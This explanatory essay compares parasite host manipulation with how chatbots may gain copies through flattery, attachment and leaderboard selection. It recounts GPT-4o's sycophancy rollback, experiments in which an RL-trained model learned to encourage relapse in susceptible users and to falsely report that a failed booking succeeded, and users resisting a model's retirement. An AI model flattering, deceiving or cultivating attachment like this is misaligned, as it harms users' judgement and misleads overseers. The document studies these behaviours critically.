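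The loss of fear was also greater in mice with more severe infections. Mice with more cysts in their brains explored more, spent less time in the compartment that smelled of home, and had higher levels of molecules that signal inflammation. The cysts were scattered across the brain, mostly in the cortex, and were not concentrated in the regions that control fear of predators. Boillat and colleagues concluded that inflammation plays a major part in the change. They also cite a parasite of the mouse gut, *Eimeria vermiformis*, which reduces mice's avoidance of predators even though its life cycle does not require a predator to eat the mouse.

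Researchers tried something like the *egt* experiment by infecting mice with strains of *Toxoplasma* that lack genes for exporting proteins into the host's cells. These mice behaved much more like uninfected ones. But the altered strains also left far fewer cysts in the brain, so the researchers could not tell whether the proteins had changed behaviour directly or had only allowed the parasite to persist. Mice infected with a strain that exported proteins normally but produced few cysts also kept their fear, which makes the second explanation more plausible.

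Inflammation caused by cysts doesn't explain everything, though. Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013), in *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion*, found that mice lacked their normal aversion to cat urine even after they had cleared most of the parasite. *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection*, a review, reports that an anti-inflammatory drug reduces the behavioural changes. But it also reports that researchers have reversed them by blocking molecular changes in small regions of the brain, which is unlikely to affect the number of cysts. The review suggests that the effect may be specific in some host species and general in others. This could reconcile the findings in rats with those in mice.

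Boillat and colleagues still call the change an adaptive manipulation. A less fearful mouse is easier for cats to catch, and other predators and scavengers that eat it can pick up the parasite too. This is a reasonable argument that the parasite benefits, but it doesn't show that selection favoured the parasite for causing the change. The parasite would get the same benefit if inflammation just happened to make mice careless.

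Human studies add little to the case. Boillat and colleagues report that about 30% of people worldwide are infected and that researchers have linked infection with schizophrenia, traffic accidents and suicide attempts. These associations could arise if a third factor raises the risk of both infection and the outcome. Even if infection did cause some of these outcomes, cats very rarely eat people, so a change in human behaviour would hardly ever help the parasite reach a cat. Boillat and colleagues also urge great caution in applying their findings from mice to human psychology.

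They suggest that the story of cat-specific attraction persisted partly because it pleased both biologists and the public. The biologist Jean-François Doherty argued in 2020 that metaphors from science fiction had encouraged exaggerated claims about host manipulation. *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, a letter about molecular research on the subject, similarly objects that crucial evidence is missing for most pairs of host and parasite. According to *Host manipulation by parasites*, a review of the book of that name, Adamo argues in one chapter that even with good reason to suspect a parasite, one should not be satisfied until somebody has identified and tested a mechanism.

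Rabies, one of Dawkins's examples, has some of the same weaknesses. Biting clearly helps a virus carried in saliva to spread, but a brain infection might disturb behaviour in many ways, and some infected animals become weak and paralysed instead of aggressive. A decisive experiment would compare two strains that reach the brain and the saliva equally well but differ in how much biting they cause. Without that comparison, the fit between biting and transmission is at best suggestive evidence of manipulation.

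### The cuckoo's begging call

A common cuckoo lays a single egg in the nest of a smaller bird such as a reed warbler. Soon after hatching, the chick throws out the warblers' own eggs or young, and the foster parents feed it for 17 to 20 days, compared with 11 to 14 for their own chicks. The cuckoo chick needs about as much food as a whole brood of warblers, so it has to get its foster parents to bring that much for one chick.

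People often supposed that the cuckoo chick's bright red mouth acts as an exaggerated signal that foster parents cannot resist. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, tested this by reddening the mouths of the hosts' own chicks. Robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave these chicks no more food than they gave other chicks.

Size alone doesn't explain how much food hosts bring a young cuckoo either. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998), in *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, put single blackbird or song thrush chicks, about as large as a young cuckoo, into reed warblers' nests. The warblers fed them less than they would a cuckoo, but brought more food when the researchers played recordings of a cuckoo or of a brood of warblers. In a separate test with ordinary warbler broods, recordings of a cuckoo or a whole brood raised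 the feeding rate, but those of a single warbler chick did not.

In 1999, Rebecca Kilner, David Noble and Nick Davies explained these results. Reed warbler parents set their feeding rate by combining the sight of open mouths in the nest with the sound of the chicks' calls. Together, the two signals indicate the chicks' needs more accurately than either does alone. A lone cuckoo chick shows only one mouth and makes up for this by calling unusually fast.

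As a simplified example, suppose the parents bring one insect an hour for each open mouth and one for each unit of calling. Four warbler chicks that together produce four units of calling receive eight insects an hour. The cuckoo has one mouth, so it needs seven units of calling to receive as many. The real relationship is more complicated. Kilner told Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*, that the 1999 study produced one equation linking need to begging and another linking begging to feeding, but that these use different units and she saw no way to combine them.

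Kilner wanted to know whether cuckoo chicks had a special trick for getting food or used the rules by which chicks and parents already communicate. "It turns out they just tap into the existing rules," she told Sridhar. The cuckoo gets only about as much food as a brood of warblers would. The warblers are doing what usually keeps their own young alive, in response to a signal that is normally reliable, which is quite unlike the common picture of a parasite overriding its host's will.

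Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo solves the same problem differently. Kilner described how its chicks display bare patches of skin on their wings that look like the open mouths of extra chicks, whereas the common cuckoo makes up for the missing mouths with sound. The common cuckoo's calls also vary with its host, as chicks in dunnock nests produce longer syllables, with a narrower range of pitch, than chicks in reed warbler nests.

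Reed warblers can reject cuckoo eggs but do not reject the chicks, and Kilner said in 2016 that biologists still did not know exactly why. Warblers that ignored all begging would starve their own chicks, so to refuse only cuckoos they would have to tell the two apart. Kilner and Naomi Langmore found that some Australian hosts do reject cuckoo chicks, so hosts can evolve defences against this sort of exploitation.

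The playback experiments changed one signal at a time and measured how the foster parents' feeding changed, so they are strong evidence that the chick's signals alter the parents' behaviour. They did not measure how many cuckoos survived to breed. We therefore have to infer that the extra food helps the cuckoo pass on its genes, but this is a safe inference because the chick depends entirely on its foster parents.

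### The cases ranked as models for AI

The cuckoo is the closest of the five cases to a chatbot. It works entirely through what its hosts see and hear, and relies on a rule they already follow for good reasons. People generally take attention, warmth and agreement as signs that somebody cares about them, which is sensible when the signs come from friends. A chatbot that produces the same signs could lead people to come back to it, or to defend it, without any special power over their minds. Most manipulation by parasites is similarly undramatic. *Potential Host Manipulation by the Aphid Parasitoid Aphidius avenae* notes, citing Poulin, that most adaptive changes after infection only alter how often the host does something it already did.

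The comparison fails on one important point, because warblers feed a cuckoo but do not copy it. The cuckoo grows up and reproduces with its own machinery. A language model has no such machinery, and in that respect it is closer to the baculovirus, which depends on the caterpillar's cells to make every new particle. The baculovirus comes second for this reason, and because researchers have tied the host's behaviour to a single inherited difference. However, the virus influences its host by changing a hormone, which has no counterpart in a conversation.

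*Toxoplasma* ranks third. Its route into the brain is unlike anything a chatbot does, but chatbots raise the same uncertainty about whether a trait was selected because it helps its carrier spread. The infection seems to make mice bolder in every respect, and training a chatbot on human ratings might likewise make it more agreeable in every respect. Some of that agreeableness might then bring in users, although nobody selected it for that. Rabies ranks fourth because its route is similar and the evidence is weaker. The fungus is the most famous case but the worst model, because it grows into its host's muscles and kills it.

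### A deletion experiment for a chatbot

The *egt* experiment is the standard of proof to aim for. In the equivalent for AI, researchers would make two versions of one model that differ in a single trait, such as how readily the model praises its users. They would assign the versions to users at random, without telling them which they had, and record how many kept using the model, paid for it or chose it over a rival. They would then measure copying by tracking whether the maker keeps each version in service, whether developers download or fine-tune it, and whether anyone trains a successor on its answers.

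The parasite studies suggest several precautions. After removing the trait, the researchers should train it back in and check that users return, as Hoover and colleagues did with *egt*. They should also confirm that the two versions are equally accurate and capable. Training that removes praise might also make a model less helpful, much as deleting *ptp* weakens the whole virus, and if users left for that reason, the researchers would overestimate the effect of praise. Finally, they should repeat the test on other models and groups of users, since *egt* affects climbing in only some hosts.

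Suppose that 43% of the people who get the flattering version still use it after three months, against 40% of those who get the plain one, so a in the linear model is 0.03. Suppose also that each extra percentage point of users raises the chance that the maker still runs that version a year later by two points, so b is 2. Flattery then adds ab = 0.06 to that chance. If flattering answers are longer and cost more to produce, the extra cost might lower the chance by c = 0.02, leaving a total advantage of 0.04.

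The number of users is fairly easy to measure, because companies can run such a comparison on millions of people. The value of b is much harder to find, because a company only occasionally decides whether to retire a model, and each decision depends on costs, rivals and lawsuits as well as on users. There are two ways around this. If a developer releases whichever version scores best on a fixed measure of user behaviour, researchers can work out from that rule how much the behaviour is worth. If a model's weights are public, thousands of people decide separately whether to download it, so researchers could offer them different versions and count the copies.

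Even a perfect deletion experiment would leave the fifth premise open, because it shows what a trait does now, not why it is there. The baculovirus probably acquired *egt* from an insect before the gene played any role in climbing, and a chatbot may have learned to flatter before flattery kept anyone subscribed. Biologists have to infer this history from living species, but a chatbot's developer may have records of which versions it compared, what it measured and which one it kept.

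## Flattery and the choice of which model to keep

OpenAI published part of such a record in May 2025, after it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. This is the best-documented case in which people's reactions decided which version of a model was deployed, so it is a good test of the second premise, that some traits raise a model's copying rate by changing what people do.

Du, Xie and colleagues point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) that people flatter deliberately, usually to gain something, whereas a chatbot's sycophancy comes from its training data and from what its developers optimise for.

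### From a rating to a release

A developer starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) described how it turns such a model into a chatbot. It first trains the model to imitate ideal answers written by people or older models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, several reward signals rate the answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. People cannot rate millions of answers, so developers commonly train a separate reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. Other signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe.

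The weight of each signal matters as much as the signal itself. Suppose that one signal rewards accuracy and another predicts a thumbs-up from the user:

Reward = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × predicted thumbs-up

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for a thumbs-up, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only accuracy counts, the honest answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6. If accuracy counts for 60% and the thumbs-up for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even if the developer never wanted flattery.

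This training changes a single model. OpenAI chooses between models later, when it has a candidate to replace the version in service. It tests the candidate's ability and safety, and its experts spend time talking to the candidate. Then it gives the candidate to a small number of users while everyone else keeps the old version. In this A/B test, the company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

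The winning model becomes the default for all users. If users' reactions decide which model wins, whatever trait produced those reactions has raised that model's copying rate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. It combined several changes involving user feedback, the chatbot's memory of its users and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

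The candidate did well in most of the tests before release, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the company's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh the experts' impressions against the users' reactions. It released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

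The new version praised people extravagantly. According to OpenAI, it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In its first, shorter post on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

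Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) added to this account in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update and kept a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. One version, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate people, but OpenAI gave more weight to the performance figures.

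The two accounts agree on the main events, including the dates, but differ on two details. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, whereas three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. The other difference matters more for the second premise. OpenAI lists usage among the things it measures in A/B tests, but says of this test only that users seemed to like the model. The claim that HH brought people back more often therefore depends on what the four employees said.

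If they are right, the case gives us a real measurement of people's behaviour and a real copying decision that followed from it. This is rare because companies normally keep both private. But it falls short of the deletion experiment, because HH differed from its predecessor in more than flattery. People may have come back because it remembered more about them or knew about more recent events. In the linear model, the live test measured ab + c for all the changes together, so we can't tell how much of it came from flattery.

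Extra flattery may have helped HH win the test, but it also led OpenAI to bring back the less flattering version within about five days, which counts against a simple version of the claim. OpenAI's most vocal users complained about HH at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Neither account mentions a fall in usage, so the company seems to have reacted to complaints and to its own judgement of the model.

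OpenAI, the selector in this case, corrected its selection criteria within weeks, much faster than a host species can evolve a defence against cuckoos. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

The correction was only partial. The restored version, known internally as GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company went back only as far as GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking, when a gene becomes common because it lies next to a useful one. GG's flattery returned to hundreds of millions of people along with its mathematics, and those copies belong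 in c because the flattery did not cause them.

The complaints also depended on the flattery being easy to see. Du and colleagues note that people who flatter often do so in front of others who may ridicule them, whereas a chatbot usually flatters one person in private. In April 2025, users drew others' attention to the flattery by complaining publicly, but they might not have done so if the change had been smaller or had affected only a few of them.

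### What flattery does to people who receive it

An experiment that changes flattery and little else can show whether flattery is likely to have contributed to HH's success. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two such experiments with 1,604 people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The version they published in *Science* (2026) added a third and raised the total to 2,405.

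The researchers first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or proposed to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than human advisers. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the action 47% of the time. The third set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers picked only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human figure is zero by design. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

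In the experiments, each participant received answers that either endorsed or disapproved of their side of a personal conflict. In two experiments, people imagined being in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read one reply. One of these also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the last experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement on a seven-point scale.

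| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, supposed author varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

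People who received endorsement also trusted the AI more. The effects were smaller in the live chat, the closest of the three to ordinary use, but all were in the same direction. A warm tone made no significant difference to whether people meant to come back. Participants thought less of an answer if they believed an AI had written it, yet the endorsement influenced them just as much. This fits earlier research that Du and colleagues describe, in which people responded well to flattery from a computer even when they recognised it as insincere.

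The researchers assigned the answers at random, so this is good evidence that endorsement makes people rate a model more highly and intend to return. It is weaker evidence about a, the effect on what people actually do. Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy "drives engagement", but they asked people about their intentions after one session and did not observe whether anyone came back. They also had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral answers as approval. So we can't tell from the results whether approval attracts users or criticism drives them away. A company choosing between two mildly different versions of a polite chatbot might see a much smaller difference.

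The harm to users' judgement bears on the fourth premise, that the change works against people's interests. The harm is clearest for the imagined conflicts, where participants became surer of a position that the forum had overwhelmingly rejected. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, and the researchers had asked for fairly ambiguous conflicts. A chatbot that disapproves of everyone will push some people to apologise when they owe no apology, so part of the difference there may be harm done by the critical version. All the participants were in the United States, and norms about apologising vary between cultures.

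Despite these reservations, the experiments make it more plausible that flattery contributed to HH's success. They changed only flattery but didn't record any decision about which model to copy. OpenAI did make such a decision, but about a version that had changed in many ways.

### Training on simulated users

The experiments and the GPT-4o case don't show what would happen if a developer kept selecting for approval over many rounds. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this on a small scale in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, talk to simulated users whose replies and ratings came from other language models. After each round, they retrained it on the conversations that had received a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

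The chatbot learned to get good ratings by harmful means within a few rounds. In one setting, simulated users described a temptation, such as returning to drugs, and rated the chatbot well if it encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them. In another, the chatbot had to book a flight with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the tool and disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

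Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging a relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the simulated users susceptible and gave each user a short background that hinted at their character. When 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, but gave everyone else sensible advice. The result held even when the backgrounds didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible.

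Suppose an A/B test compares a chatbot with a new version that flatters 2% of users in a way that raises their chance of returning from 40% to 70%, and treats all others as before. The average return rate rises by 0.6 percentage points. A company with millions of users would notice the gain, but would have no reason to think it came from a few people whom the chatbot treated very differently. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not help either, because the trained model scored the same as the original when 2% of users were susceptible.

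Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. OpenAI's rollback was similarly limited, since the company removed the blatant flattery after complaints but a milder form remained.

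The experiment used small models from 2024 and involved no real people, but it is still the clearest demonstration that selection for approval can produce manipulation in a model that began with almost none. Because the researchers set the link from ratings to training themselves, it does not show how strongly any company's decisions follow its users' ratings. One detail of the GPT-4o case makes the result more relevant to deployed chatbots. OpenAI found that a chatbot's memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this is general, and memory provides the kind of cue that the model in the experiment used to tell people apart.

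### Public rankings as selectors

Companies also learn what people like from public rankings. The best known is Chatbot Arena, a website run by an organisation called LMArena. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used for rating chess players and sports teams. On the scale that the site uses, a model whose score is d points higher than its opponent's should win with probability

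P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 11 points means winning about 52% of the time, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

Voters respond to style and tone as well as content. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, recalculated the ranking after adjusting for answer length and for headings, bold type and lists, and several models changed places. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025), an analysis for LMArena, also adjusted for emotional tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Emojis made almost no difference, and length mattered much more than tone. After the adjustment for style and tone, xAI's Grok-3 fell in the ranking and Anthropic's more sober Claude 3.7 rose.

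These findings are observational, and Chen and colleagues warn that cheerful answers may also be better answers. Cheerfulness also differs from sycophancy, since a chatbot can cheerfully tell someone they are wrong. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, endorsement made people want to come back, while warmth made no significant difference. Tone may count for more on Chatbot Arena because voters see two answers side by side and often have no personal stake in the question.

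A ranking becomes a selector when a developer uses it to decide which version to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models and found that some companies were doing this on a large scale. Meta tested 27 private versions on the ranking site in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten between January and March. A company could withdraw the versions it did not like and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues note that a developer often ends up with several candidates of similar quality, and a clear lead on a ranking can decide which one becomes the official model.

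Picking the best of several scores also rewards luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores will still look better than it is. In biological terms, the higher-scoring copy succeeded by drift, since the two copies had the same traits.

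Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how much private testing raises a model's score. Singh and colleagues estimated the gain from a simulation, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objected that such figures depend on how much variation the simulation assumes. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it expects the effect to vanish as new votes come in. LMArena's estimate seems the better guide to the part of the gain that is due to luck. Both sides have an interest in the answer, as LMArena runs the ranking and several of its critics work for Cohere, a company that competes on it.

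Real differences between the candidates matter more for the second premise than luck does. When they exist, private testing selects the version that voters prefer, for whatever reason they prefer it. LMArena defends this, arguing that the site helps companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues also found that training on the site's data raised a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% but brought little improvement on other tasks. LMArena replied that this test uses 500 fixed requests and that another AI model, not human voters, judges the answers. If the finding carries over to real votes, a ranking selects partly for skill at winning on that ranking.

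Such selection need not give a trait more copies, because the version of a model that people rate may not be the one released. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that came second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That version gave long, expressive answers full of emojis, while the one Meta released to the public was plainer. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

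The winning style drew attention to Maverick, but anyone whom the ranking persuaded to download the model received the plainer version. The style therefore failed the feedback test, because it led people to copy a version without it. LMArena then added the public version to its ranking and tightened its rules. This corrected the ranking, but it also means that a company that wants a high score must now release the version that earned it, including its style.

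### Flattery in current models

If selection for flattery were strong and nothing opposed it, newer models should flatter more than older ones. Early research pointed that way. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of how sycophancy gets into models, cites Perez and colleagues' finding that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. But model size doesn't measure selection by users, and the recent figures are hard to compare with one another.

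*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) gives figures from Anthropic's automated audit, which scores unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or apology from 1 to 10. Over about 4,000 test investigations of each model, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, averaged 1.60, against 1.77 for Opus 5. The improvement is small, both scores are close to the bottom of the scale, and the company measured its own product. The definition may also miss some of what Cheng and colleagues studied, since a person who asks whether he behaved well has prompted the approval he receives.

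Independent researchers more often use a test called ELEPHANT, which measures how much a model protects a user's self-image. In one part, the model responds to Reddit posts, and an AI judge assesses whether each response validates the writer, avoids direct advice or accepts the writer's description of events without question. Another part presents the same dispute from both sides and checks whether the model agrees with whoever is asking. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) applied an adapted form of this test to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers gave each model the same 1,000 prompts through its ordinary app and through its programming interface.

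Differences between the two routes matter because an app can add its own instructions and settings. In April 2025, OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery by changing the system prompt without changing the weights. Some of the flattery that brings people back may therefore come from the app, and copying the model's weights would not copy that part.

Researchers also disagree about where sycophancy comes from. The usual explanation is that developers train models on human preferences, and people prefer agreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes this and tests models at successive stages of training to find where sycophancy emerges. One of its measures is how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. In 2024, Williams and colleagues had noted that nobody knew how much sycophancy came from reinforcement learning and how much from the text that models first learn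 from.

If most of the flattery comes from that text, this would weaken the fifth premise, which concerns why the trait is there, but it would weaken the second much less. Natural selection acts on mutations that arise for reasons unrelated to their usefulness, and a live test can likewise favour a flattering version wherever its flattery came from. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy varied enough between answers for people to respond to it, and the April update made it vary between versions of one model.

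Companies now select both for and against flattery. A developer can score each candidate for sycophancy and reject the worst, as OpenAI promised to do after the rollback. But in October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told OpenAI's staff that the newer and safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. If people act as Cheng's participants said they would, a version that flatters slightly more than its rivals but still passes the sycophancy test would help to meet that goal.

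## Attachment, engagement and persuasion

Attachment could raise a model's copying rate more directly than flattery does, because attached users ask for the same weights to stay in service, while people who enjoy flattery can get it from any chatbot that flatters them. Some users attached to GPT-4o, for example, twice tried to stop OpenAI from withdrawing it. A chatbot might also gain copies by keeping people in conversation longer or by persuading them.

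### GPT-4o's withdrawal and return

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed eight older models from the consumer versions of ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that OpenAI gave no notice. Open conversations moved to the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. VentureBeat reported that only enterprise and education customers kept the old models, for 60 days.

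Complaints spread on Reddit immediately. On 8 August, Altman replied there that OpenAI would restore GPT-4o for ChatGPT Plus subscribers and "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August, everyone on a paid plan could select it again. Free users had to subscribe for 20 dollars a month to use it, according to Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes Altman's explanation that people's attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He also called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on for their work.

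The protesters had both emotional and practical motives. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of attachment, such as treating GPT-4o as a companion, in 402 of them (27%). Only 93 posts combined attachment with practical dependence. Other people had built working routines around GPT-4o's habits, or objected to OpenAI making the choice for them. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to classify them. These posts also expressed both attachment and doubt about the replacement. Both samples include only people who cared enough to post, so they don't show how common attachment was among GPT-4o's users.

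It is also unclear which trait people were attached to. Many protesters called the newer models cold or robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, disputes that empathy was the difference. Any model that stays the default for 451 days also becomes familiar to many people, so attachment may be partly a result of having many copies as well as a cause of keeping them.

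### What the campaign gained

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for 185 days after 12 August. To judge how much of that was due to attachment, we can compare it with other models that OpenAI removed on the same day and then restored. The removal dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

| Model | Access after the restoration | Removed from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All paid users, in the main menu | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
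| GPT-4.1 | Paid users, through an extra setting | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| o4-mini | Paid users, through an extra setting | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | Pro subscribers only | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | Paid users, through an extra setting | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |

GPT-4o, the most loved of these models, got a better place in the menu but did not stay available the longest. OpenAI removed it on the same day as GPT-4.1, which the company had described as a specialist in coding, and six months before o3. The comparison is imperfect, because the protest over GPT-4o may also have brought the other models back, and o3 did different work.

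While GPT-4o was still in service, OpenAI also diverted some of the conversations in which users were most likely to grow attached to it. In September 2025, Nick Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had chosen.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced the final retirement of GPT-4o, saying that it wanted to focus on the models most people used and that newer models now had the improvements GPT-4o's supporters had asked for. Its figure of 0.1% of users choosing GPT-4o each day seems to include free users, who could not select the model, so the share among those who could was probably higher. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users would be hundreds of thousands of people.

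The second campaign was vocal but did not change the retirement date. During a live podcast a week before the retirement, a host told Altman that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving, according to Fortune (2026). Altman replied that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more". In August, OpenAI had given no notice and had nothing similar to offer. By February, ChatGPT's users could set how warm and enthusiastic its newer models were. Users' attachment gave OpenAI a reason to keep GPT-4o, but that reason weakened once another model could satisfy some of the same people.

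Users' attachment also counted against GPT-4o. OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as Roon wrote on X that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, one researcher warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which the researcher considered a safety problem. In the linear model, b can be negative for attachment if the people who decide about copying see it as a defect.

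Some users still had access to GPT-4o after February. Business, enterprise and education customers could use it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers lost the version closest to the one in ChatGPT on 17 February, but could still pay to use two older versions, from August and November 2024, which OpenAI plans to shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its policy is to give at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. The versions still running therefore differ slightly from the model that the protesters wanted to save.

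People have also asked to keep models other than GPT-4o. On OpenAI's developer forum, users have asked for a "genuine behavioral replacement" for GPT-4.1 before it is retired, and for older synthetic voices to be kept. Familiarity and the difficulty of switching may explain much of this, and they help keep almost any established product in use.

### Anthropic's commitments on retired models

Anthropic has adopted a policy that makes a model's preservation depend less on its popularity. It has promised to store the weights of released models and of models in significant internal use. It has also promised to interview each model it retires and write a report on it. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process.

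Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives several reasons for the policy: retiring a model is a loss to users who value it, limits research, and may pose risks to AI safety and to the models' welfare. Anthropic still retires models because the cost and complexity of offering them to the public grow roughly in proportion to their number, according to a statement quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* adds that retiring models frees computing capacity for new releases, and that the company hopes to make past models public again at some point.

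Storing every model gives none of them an advantage, because it raises W₀, the starting point in the linear model, by the same amount whether a model is charming or dull. Opus 3 is a more interesting case because paying users can still talk to it. Users' attachment could have influenced the decision to keep it available, but Anthropic's reasons also include research and the model's welfare, neither of which requires the model to have changed anybody's behaviour.

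### When a user says goodbye

Attachment matters when a company retires a model, which happens rarely, but a chatbot that prolongs conversations affects daily use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. These apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or source of emotional support. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they profit from longer use.

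The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They found a farewell in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and in 23.2% of 2,650 on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. More than half of the longest conversations included one.

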